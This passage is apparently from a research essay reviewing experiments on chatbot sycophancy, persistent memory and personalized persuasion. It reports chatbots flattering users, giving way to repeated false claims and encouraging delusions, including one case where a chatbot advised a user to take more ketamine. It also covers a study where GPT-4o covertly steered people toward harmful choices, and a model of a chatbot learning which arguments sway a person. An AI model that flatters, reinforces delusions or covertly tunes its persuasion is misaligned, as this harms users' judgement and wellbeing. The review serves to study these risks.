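| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm. Most of the gap in confidence comes from people who saw random numbers and became less confident in their guesses, usually with good reason. Confidence rose only 5.4 points under default behavior. Before the final rating, 16 percent of the random group dropped out, compared with 2 percent of the confirming group. Still, the random sequences didn't depend on the participant's guess, much like Chandra and colleagues' control, and here too people did better with the loop open.

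### Attitudes and real decisions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total on political topics such as gun control, abortion and immigration. The first had 1,083 participants, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026). Some discussed gun control with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or GPT-4o without special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

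Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. To the researchers' surprise, GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity. Their third experiment separated validation from information. Chatbots that only validated and chatbots that only disagreed, without offering facts, left people about equally extreme. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on extremity, as the model of the truthful sycophant would suggest.

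*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for personal disputes. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

The best evidence against escalation is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard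 deviations closer together if they had talked to it than if they hadn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted the opposite.

A more sycophantic version, in which 77 percent of considerations favored the user's leaning, removed most of this convergence but didn't push people further apart than no chat at all. At ordinary levels of sycophancy, the useful information in the replies outweighed its effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. About three quarters of the 102 other models they checked were less sycophantic than their standard chatbot, so it wasn't unusually blunt.

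They also point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one instructed to be the opposite. A difference in people's conviction could mean that the sycophantic AI raised it, the other AI lowered it, or both.

The experiments differed in ways that help reconcile their results. In the number game, the chatbot was the only source of evidence and could make all of it fit the user's guess. In the decision experiment, over a third of the considerations went against the user, who could also draw on their own preferences and knowledge. The conversations were also short, with four or five replies from the chatbot. In Chandra and colleagues' model, five supportive replies in a row would raise the ideal user's confidence from 50 percent to only 88 percent. Three-minute chats can show which way a belief starts to move, but they provide little evidence about what happens in a conversation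 that lasts all night.

Conversation can also weaken a belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20 percent. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs that people with extreme views held to them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed, though this finding was exploratory.

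### How often models give way

A spiral also requires a model that goes along with the user. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. The share of responses that affirmed the false statement ranged from 0.08 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3 percent for ChatGPT 3.5. It was 3.1 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and below 1.5 percent for the other four models.

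Most of these models resisted very well, and all seven are now old, but the weakest is still informative. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth, although the user had added no argument and only the context window had changed. Kelley reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that four of the seven models corrected all their errors when they were shown them in a fresh conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors.

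These rates don't carry over directly to the woman and her sister. A model can check a claim about fungi against a great deal of training text, but it has none about her family. In the Arizona test, models gave way more often on obscure topics. Her suspicion is also a matter of interpretation, so a model can encourage it without affirming anything plainly false.

### Case reports and lawsuits

The cases that drew public attention to spirals are much more dramatic than anything in the experiments. Chandra and colleagues recount that Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men kept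 spiraling even after they suspected that their chatbots were flattering them.

By late 2025 the Human Line Project, which documents such cases, had collected almost 300. Press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies. These numbers show that people have come to harm while talking to chatbots, but not how often chatbots cause the harm. The claims in the lawsuits are allegations, and the collected cases leave out everyone who had similar conversations and was fine. Some of the people in these cases might have developed delusions anyway. Torres's conversations lasted weeks, so his case doesn't show the effect of a single conversation.

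Chat logs provide better detail. According to Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create ‘Amplification Spiral’ that Could Trigger ‘AI Psychosis’*, Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 users and found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages. Conversations tended to continue after a chatbot endorsed a delusion. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from people with delusional thinking to model how influence between user and chatbot builds up and fades. Such logs can show whether the user or the chatbot escalated first, but not what the same person would have believed without the chatbot, or with one that didn't respond to their growing certainty.

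### Isolating the loop

A randomized experiment could test whether beliefs escalate within one conversation. Participants would start with a mild suspicion or an uncertain opinion and talk to a standard chatbot, with memory off, for an hour or more. They would rate their certainty before the conversation, every ten minutes during it, and again a week later.

One group would use the chatbot normally. For a second group, a program would rewrite each message before it reached the model, keeping the questions and facts but always expressing the same certainty as the participant's first message. The program would also have to remove the participant's later certainty from the conversation history. The chatbot could be just as agreeable and relevant, but it would have no information about how the belief had changed. A control group would discuss something unrelated.

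A difference between the rewritten and control groups would measure ordinary persuasion. If the normal group became more certain than the rewritten group, and the gap widened during the conversation, the feedback loop would be responsible. If these two groups ended up equally certain, a chatbot might still be changing beliefs, but the user's rising certainty wouldn't be causing the change.

The experiment would have to be large. If the loop adds 1.5 points of certainty on a 100-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect requires about 1,600 people per group. The experiment would also have to exclude people at risk of psychosis, the group that Dohnány and colleagues worry about most, so a null result would not settle whether conversation alone can escalate their beliefs.

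## What persistent memory lets a chatbot observe

With persistent memory, a belief a user formed on Monday may already be in the context window on Tuesday. How much this adds to a feedback loop depends on what the product stores and how the stored text changes the replies.

### From a list of notes to a profile

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory has developed. The original system, saved memories, came out in April 2024. The model wrote notes during a conversation, but only when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date, so in August they would still list the Singapore trip as upcoming.

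In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past conversations and records what seems useful, whether or not the user asked for it. This supplemented the saved notes until June 2026, when OpenAI released a version that works as a memory system on its own. The new version also updates what it has stored, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as one the user has taken. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the result is a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary may omit some of what the system remembers.

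OpenAI tested the successive systems on three tasks. The Decoder reports that the success rate for recalling facts about a user rose from 41.5 percent in 2024 to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and the score for keeping up with the passage of time rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent.

All three tests reward the correct use of information, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian or recommending a flash that fits the underwater camera the user already owns. None measures whether a reply changed what the user believes, so a company could raise these scores to 100 percent without selecting for influence. The test of keeping up with time comes closest to a feedback loop because it rewards a system for registering changes in the user. OpenAI's examples concern trips and locations, but the same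 process could presumably update a note about an opinion.

### What ChatGPT wrote down

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the notes themselves in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 ChatGPT users who requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it for research. The data contained 2,050 memories, all from the saved list and none from the profiles that dreaming generates.

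ChatGPT created 96 percent of these memories without an explicit request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few that users phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the result much.

Psychological information appeared in 52 percent of the 2,050 memories. One example in the paper concerns a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. Of the psychological memories, 73 percent recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only 11 percent, or roughly 120 memories, recorded beliefs, even though that category included values and self-image.

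Desires can be useful for persuasion too. For example, a note that someone longs to quit their job suggests which investment scheme will appeal to them. Health information appeared in the saved memories of 35 percent of the participants, despite OpenAI's policy of not storing such details unless the user asks. Notes like these might help a model recognize the gameable users that Williams and colleagues worry about.

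The memories were mostly faithful to what users had said. Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent were grounded in the user's own words, but this measures overlap in wording, and an inaccurate memory can reuse the user's words. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is probably right, but the same kind of inference could turn a question about a conspiracy theory into a note that the user believes it.

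Another memory in the paper records that a user did not know what a Gantt chart was and then learned that it is a project management tool. This change in belief is mundane, but it shows that the store can hold results as well as observations, though only 7 percent of the psychological memories were categorized as knowledge.

### Other assistants and connected accounts

Other assistants remember in broadly similar ways. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of notes about the user into the context at the start of a conversation, judging by hidden instructions extracted from them. ChatGPT could write notes after any turn, but Claude wrote them at the end of a session.

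Chatbots also draw on different sources of information about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini could draw on a user's web search history, and that Meta's assistant tailored its replies with data from Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI says ChatGPT can now use files and connected apps such as Gmail.

These sources matter because they record what people do outside the chat. If a user agrees in a chat to sell some shares, a confirmation email from their broker the next morning is much better evidence that they changed their mind than anything they typed. A search history can reveal a worry the user has never mentioned to the chatbot.

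Memory affects what the assistant does as well as what it observes. ChatGPT can use remembered details when it writes web searches. OpenAI gives the example of using a dietary preference to search for restaurants. If ChatGPT did the same with a political or medical belief, the user's opinion would influence which evidence it found.

A proactive agent, meaning one that starts messages or tasks without a prompt, would not have to wait for the user to bring up the shares, as an ordinary assistant does. It could raise the subject on a day when the market had fallen, then look for the broker's email to see what happened. ChatGPT's memory page already lets users specify which topics it should bring up and when, a useful feature that is also a small step in this direction. Steering beliefs this way remains hypothetical. The experiments on memory mostly use ordinary chat, and Pulipaka and colleagues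 left agents that use tools or plan over several steps to future work.

### How a profile changes the replies

Jain and colleagues tested how context about a user affects a model's replies. They had 38 American college students replace their usual chatbot for two weeks with one that ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, and the students sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models either a student's conversation history or a memory profile they had distilled from it, and compared the replies with the models' replies without any context.

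The researchers measured two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. They took ten Reddit stories in which forum readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong, rewrote them as questions a student might ask, and counted the replies that didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. The students rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views.

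The results for agreement sycophancy varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Rate without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
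| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles raised the share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user by 45 points, from 30 percent to about 75 percent. The students' full conversations raised it by only 12 points, even though they contained everything that went into the profiles and more. So the information in the profiles can't explain the difference. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this kind of instruction may matter more than the information about the user.

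Some of the effect doesn't require any information about the user. The researchers also filled the context with synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which had nothing to do with the student. Agreement sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini. I would not lean too hard on the Llama figure, 

because 55 percent of the synthetic contexts made that model produce gibberish and the researchers had to exclude them. Still, the same pattern in three models suggests that a long context can make a model more agreeable without revealing anything about what the user believes.

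Perspective sycophancy did depend on the user. Adding the conversation history made no significant difference on average for the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. But when a model could infer a student's political views very accurately, its explanations moved toward those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This effect is smaller than the rise in agreement, but it is more relevant to a feedback loop because the reply varies with the user's belief.

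### Later tests on newer models

GPT 5.1, the newest model in that study, was resistant, but later tests found the problem in newer models too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages, each written on behalf of a particular invented user to draw unwarranted agreement from the model. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for the much older GPT-4o Mini.

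Irrelevant context did not have the same effect in this experiment. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long series of math, science and coding questions slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The user's own profile increased such agreement by 7 points, but by only about 4 when those questions came between the profile and the user's message. A stored profile may therefore matter most at the start of a conversation.

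*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, by contrast, that the effect is less personal. It sorted the questions that produced sycophantic replies by how many user profiles triggered the problem. For 57.8 percent of these questions, at least three quarters of the profiles triggered sycophancy, and only 5.5 percent of the questions were specific to a few profiles. Both findings can be right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit one user, so another user's profile would often be irrelevant to it. A question that gets a sycophantic answer with almost any profile may be one on which the model tends to agree with everyone.

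Turning a conversation into notes can also cause problems. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a scientific misconception or a moral rule that would excuse bad behavior. A model then answered a related question with either the full conversation or notes from a commercial memory system in its context. The researchers counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to the one the user's mistake implied.

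On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this in 5.7 percent of cases with the full conversation and 41.2 percent with notes from a system called Mem0. On the science questions, the rates were 1.1 and 3.5 percent. The researchers mostly blamed compression. Mem0's notes on a moral conversation averaged 47 tokens, enough for the user's claim but not for the context that would have corrected it. But when the simulated user had been right and the model wrong, stored notes led models to the right answer in 72 to 87 percent of the moral cases.

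Even one mistaken memory can change a chatbot's answer to a factual question. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a mistaken memory, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before a neutral question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24.3 to 52.3 percent, and its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent.

The most alarming figures come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested 18 models on questions that called for an objective answer, with the user's beliefs or identity in memory. The median model failed on more than 97 percent of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59 percent. But the researchers used combinations of memories and questions that a search procedure had already found to make several models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. Both choices raise the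 failure rates, so the figures don't show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4 percent of the tests that required it to use a relevant memory, yet it failed every sycophancy test. Across all the models, the two failure rates were only weakly related. The rising recall scores that OpenAI reports are therefore very weak evidence of whether memory makes ChatGPT more sycophantic.

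### How common the problem is in real use

In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. This is compatible with the experiments. Suppose one conversation in 20 raises a question on which the model shouldn't agree with the user, and a profile adds 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement in those conversations. Memory would then cause one extra bad reply in about 290 conversations, which could easily go unnoticed in a company's overall figures. Someone who discussed the same suspicion with the chatbot every night would get such replies far more often.

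The statement is also weaker than it sounds because OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that its release process had no specific tests for sycophancy at the time, so it wasn't well placed to find a broad increase. The statement also predates the system ChatGPT uses now. The academic studies have a gap too. Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features to outside developers, and the commercial versions may handle beliefs better or worse.

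### Which parts of the loop memory supplies

Memory can let a chatbot meet the first two parts of the four-part test, observing a user's belief and acting on it. The observations are patchy, since few of the notes in the ChatGPT data recorded beliefs, but the experiments leave little doubt that a recorded belief can change a reply.

Bensal and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other two parts, which are observing a result and using it to choose the next action. In one version of their experiment, the simulated assistant argued against the user's mistaken moral rule. With Mem0, later answers followed the rule in 42.1 percent of cases when the user had held firm, and in 6.9 percent when the user had conceded. The assistant had tried to change a belief, the memory store had recorded the change, and that record affected a reply in a later conversation. This closed the loop across sessions,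 although both the user and the assistant were software.

This loop is limited, however. The later answers followed the user's last known belief, and nothing suggests that the model chose them for their effect on the user. Mem0's notes would have been a poor basis for such a choice, because they apparently preserved the user's belief but not the assistant's failed argument against it, and a system can't improve its arguments using notes that omit them. With Mem0, later answers followed the user's rule in 43.7 percent of cases when the assistant had supported it and 42.1 percent when the assistant had argued against it without success. Another memory system, Zep, kept more of the assistant's side, with rates of 24.8 and 15.7 percent.

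A count of how many stored notes record a change of mind together with its cause would help settle whether deployed memory goes beyond this. Researchers could look for such notes in donated data, as Dash and colleagues did for psychological information, but they would need the newer profiles as well as the old lists.

Researchers could also run an experiment on a commercial chatbot with memory switched on, using pairs of accounts with nearly identical histories. In each history, a user is unsure about leaving a job, and the assistant offers one argument about money and another about family. The money argument changes the first user's mind, and the family argument changes the second's. A week later, both users ask whether to move to another city. If the chatbot emphasizes money to the first user and family to the second, its memory has carried over information about which argument worked.

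This could still be ordinary adaptation, because people tend to be persuaded by what they care about. The experiment would therefore need a third account, whose user says money matters most to them but never changes their mind. If the chatbot gives this user the same reply as it gives the user whom the money argument persuaded, it is probably just fitting its advice to a preference. If it emphasizes money more for the persuaded user, that would be evidence that it selects arguments by their past effect on that person's beliefs.

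## Whether personalization changes beliefs more

Experiments on people are needed to show whether tailored replies persuade better than generic ones, and their results partly conflict. Tests of how memory changes a model's replies can't show this, because a user can get a more flattering answer without changing their beliefs.

### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received a growing summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the survey version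 received a fixed summary of their questionnaire answers.

Participants rated both personalized versions as much more personalized than the control, but personalization had no detectable effect on most of the preregistered outcomes. Average closeness to the chatbot was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. The personalized groups also did not report deeper or more intimate conversations.

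The researchers tested over-reliance with a task about new uses for a household item. Participants believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, and the AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Neither personalized group accepted more of the impossible suggestions than the control group.

Time had a much larger effect. Closeness rose by 0.19 standard deviations per session in the control group and at a similar rate in the other two groups. People in all three groups also came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful. Since every group talked to a chatbot, the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of spending a week in a study.

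Two exploratory results suggest that memory may have had effects that the main measures didn't detect. In the household task, the memory group accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.17, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The number of pieces of personal information in people's messages also rose in all groups, but it rose about 60 percent faster with memory, and averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group.

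Neither result is firm. The team didn't correct the first result for the number of comparisons it made, and the difference in average disclosures narrowly missed statistical significance. Accepting a plausible suggestion also isn't a mistake. The disclosure result is more interesting for a feedback loop because a user who reveals more gives the system more to observe, even if their beliefs don't change.

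In the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey. Stored information can't explain the memory group's result, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers suggest that its instructions to personalize, which were already in place, may have been the cause. By the fifth session, the survey group had closed about half of its gap with the control group.

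These results concern how people see and use chatbots. The trial tested relationship advice but did not directly measure whether the advice changed anyone's beliefs. If someone decided during the week that their partner was selfish, the results would not show it. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers instructed all three versions not to. That was responsible, but it removed one way the chatbot could change beliefs, which makes the trial a weaker test of the mutual reinforcement view.

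### A month with or without memory

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial mainly tested what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait, to vary how strongly Meta's Llama 3.1 sought a relationship with the user. Separately, they gave half of the participants a version with memory, which received summaries of earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. The summaries covered facts, preferences, emotions and the advice the chatbot had already given.

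| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Effect of memory | Effect of seeking a relationship rather than avoiding one |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | Not significant | +7.4 |
| How likeable it is | Not significant | +5.4 |
| Whether it is more a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +4.5 | +11.0 |

Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health either, even though people noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. Friendliness could also be mistaken for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalized than the others.

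The last two rows of the table show beliefs about AI, not about the user's own life or politics. Giving the chatbot memory changed both slightly, though it wasn't instructed to change them. A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot also raised the belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points. In a parallel trial with 1,506 people, a single session had no detectable effect on that belief a month later. A single-session experiment could therefore miss such a change.

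The trial also included weekly tasks in which participants discussed moral dilemmas and a charity donation with the chatbot. The results would be more direct evidence on whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive, but Kirk and colleagues kept them for a separate paper.

### Why the persuasion experiments disagree

Experiments on persuasion usually measure beliefs by asking people how far they agree with a statement before and after the persuasion attempt. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), studied 76,977 British participants and 19 language models. The models were instructed to persuade each person on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

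The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. One gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. Another trained the model on conversations that included this information and nine other details, such as age, education and party. The third used a reward model with the same information to choose among candidate replies. Taken together, personalization added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than one point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive.

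Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reported a much larger effect in the debate experiment that Li and colleagues were cautious about. People debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates one side received basic information about its opponent, such as age, gender and political affiliation. The main result, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), was that people had 82 percent higher odds of moving toward their opponent's position when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a human without it. For example, if 30 percent of people would move toward the human's position, 44 percent would move toward GPT-4's.

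That comparison changes both the debater and the debater's access to personal information. Without personal information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). According to the review, this suggests that personalization was crucial, but I think that overinterprets the result.

A significant result and a nonsignificant one can differ only slightly, so the informative comparison is between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) has a similar limitation on this question. Its main finding, that language models outperform humans in donation appeals across levels of personalization, compares models with humans.

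*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) compared personalized messages with generic ones. As Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, ChatGPT wrote marketing, political and health messages to match participants' personality traits or political ideology. Participants found these messages significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and the messages also had significantly more influence on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate.

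| Experiment | What the AI adapted to | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion, reasons, demographics, politics | The same kind of conversation without this information | Agreement on a 100-point scale | +0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Basic demographics and politics | Debates between two humans | Odds of moving toward the opponent | 82% higher |
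| Matz and colleagues | Personality or ideology | Generic messages | Perceived persuasiveness, willingness to pay or donate | Significantly higher |

The three results conflict less than they appear to, and the baseline explains much of the gap between Hackenburg and Salvi. Hackenburg's 0.43 points is what personal information adds to an already persuasive AI, while Salvi's 82 percent also includes any advantage GPT-4 has over an ordinary person in an online debate. The amount of personal information can't explain the gap, since Hackenburg's models had more of it than Salvi's GPT-4 and gained less.

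Advertisers need a profile to tailor an advertisement to its reader, but a chatbot can also respond to what the user says. If a user objects that a new rail line costs too much, the model can answer that objection without a profile. An "unpersonalized" conversation is therefore already partly tailored. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the gap was 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. Some of that gap must come from the conversation's extra length and information, but the model's ability to respond probably contributes.

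Finally, the experiments measured different things. People can find an advertisement persuasive because it is obviously aimed at them without thinking any better of the phone it is selling. Willingness to pay is a better measure than perceived persuasiveness, but it doesn't measure belief either.

### Personalization with a hidden agenda

In a debate, people know that their opponent is trying to change their mind. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether personalization matters more when people don't know this. 1,035 people from the US and UK each picked an everyday question about money, work, health, privacy or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

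The chatbot had secret instructions to steer some participants toward a harmful end, such as overwork, needless spending or dependence on the chatbot, and others toward a prosocial one, such as rest or cheaper alternatives. For the rest, it had no agenda. In each group, half of the chatbots received a profile with the participant's demographics, personality, values and initial belief and had to use it, while the other half had instructions to stay generic.

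| Agenda | Average shift, generic | Average shift, personalized | Spread of shifts (standard deviation), generic and personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | +10.4 | 20.6 and 22.8 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 | 21.2 and 22.2 |
| None | +3.5 | −0.5 | 20.5 and 23.3 |

The shifts are in points on a 100-point scale, and in the first two rows a positive number means the belief moved in the direction the agenda required. Harmful agendas shifted beliefs but prosocial ones didn't, perhaps because most people already agreed that rest is good for them. Personalization made no significant difference (p = 0.35). Shen and colleagues suggest that current models already fit their language to the context so well that a profile adds little. They also note that an earlier experiment with short political messages, by Hackenburg and Margetts, found mixed gains from targeting, so the format can't fully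 explain the result.

But this null result is much less precise than Hackenburg's. Across the two agendas, the personalized versions moved beliefs about 1.5 points further, and the published averages and spreads imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1.7 to 4.8. That range includes no effect, an effect of 0.43 points, and one ten times that size. With shifts this variable, an experiment would need about 41,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.43-point difference, and only Hackenburg's was anywhere near large enough.

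The condition in the last row is the closest to an ordinary assistant, which has a profile but no instruction to persuade. Its average effect on beliefs was statistically equivalent to zero.

### What an average can hide

An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that personalization moves everyone by about half a point, which would hardly matter to any of them. It could equally mean that personalization moves 4.3 percent of people by ten points and has no effect on the rest. Among a million users, 43,000 would then have substantially different beliefs. The average is the same in both cases, and a small experiment would probably find no effect in either.

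Opposite reactions can also cancel out in a group average. Some people may like a chatbot that knows them while others find it presumptuous, as the early reluctance to take advice in the DeepMind trial suggests. In Shen's experiment, individual beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction, which is far more than the average net change in any group. Some of that movement is noise, since few people would put a slider in exactly the same place twice.

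If personalization affects people very differently, their shifts should be more spread out with it than without it. The last column of Shen's table shows this in all three rows. The pattern is suggestive, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. Spread is also insensitive to effects on a small group. If 4.3 percent of people moved an extra ten points, the standard deviation would rise only from 21 to about 21.1.

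Kirk and colleagues looked directly for a minority by following each person over the month. They found that 23 percent came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder when the week's conversations ended, a pattern they associate with dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one. If the chatbot also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one more person for every 11.

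The classification counts even slight trends, so it includes many people who have nothing like an addiction. The team also didn't test whether memory made the pattern more common. Still, the method could be applied to beliefs, where it would identify people whom a group average hides. These people matter more if training rewards a model for recognizing them, a possibility Williams and colleagues raised about gameable users.

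### Tailoring once and learning from reactions

In most of these experiments, the chatbot adapts to a profile that the researchers collected beforehand, but doesn't revise the profile when an argument fails. A system that learned from each reaction could be much more persuasive, and a short experiment wouldn't detect the difference.

Suppose there are five kinds of argument for some policy, and only one works on any given person. Each time a chatbot uses that kind, the person moves three points toward the policy. One chatbot picks a kind at random each time. A second uses a profile to pick one kind for each person and never switches. It picks correctly for 30 percent of people, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. A third has no profile, but tries each kind in turn until it detects one that works, then keeps using it.

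| Conversations | Random choice | Fixed guess from a profile | Learning from reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 24.0 |

After one conversation, the profile adds 0.3 points, close to what Hackenburg measured, and learning adds nothing. After ten, the learning chatbot has moved people four times as far as one that chooses at random. The profile's average of 9 points comes from three people in ten who move by 30 points, while the other seven don't move at all. These numbers are invented, and they favor the learning system because real people get tired of hearing the same argument and their reactions are harder to read.

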